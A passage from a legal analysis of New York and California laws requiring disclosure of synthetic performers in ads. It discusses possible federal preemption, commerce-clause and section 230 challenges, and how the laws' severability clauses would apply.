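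The order names neither performer law. It names only Colorado's AI Act, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, though the firm warned that officials could target many others. The order required the Commerce Department to evaluate "existing" laws by March 2026. New York's law had been enacted by then, but SB 1050 was still a bill, so the department had no reason to include it in its first evaluation.

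A suit based on interstate commerce would face a difficult precedent. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Both performer laws treat local and out-of-state advertisers alike. New York's law would be most vulnerable to such a suit if the state tried to penalize an advertisement that ran only in Ohio, which the law's text does not clearly rule out. A claim that the laws conflict with federal regulations also looks weak, because an advertiser can label a synthetic performer and still follow the FTC's guides on endorsements.

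### If a court strikes down part of a law

Both acts have severability clauses, which are meant to keep the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down part of it. New York's clause limits a ruling to the "clause, sentence, paragraph, subdivision, section or part" in dispute and states that the legislature would have passed the rest anyway. California's also covers invalid applications. If a court decided that the state could not require labels for cheering crowds, the clause would expressly keep section 17610 in force for spokeswomen. New York's clause does not mention applications, although judges often limit a ruling to the circumstances before them.

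If a court struck down only California's rule on wording, advertisers would still owe a clear and conspicuous disclosure but could phrase it themselves, as they can in New York. A successful section 230 challenge to the removal duty for online platforms would leave the duty on television stations in place. Neither law's severability clause could save much if a court struck down the basic duty to disclose. In New York, mainly the 1965 rule on dealers would remain.
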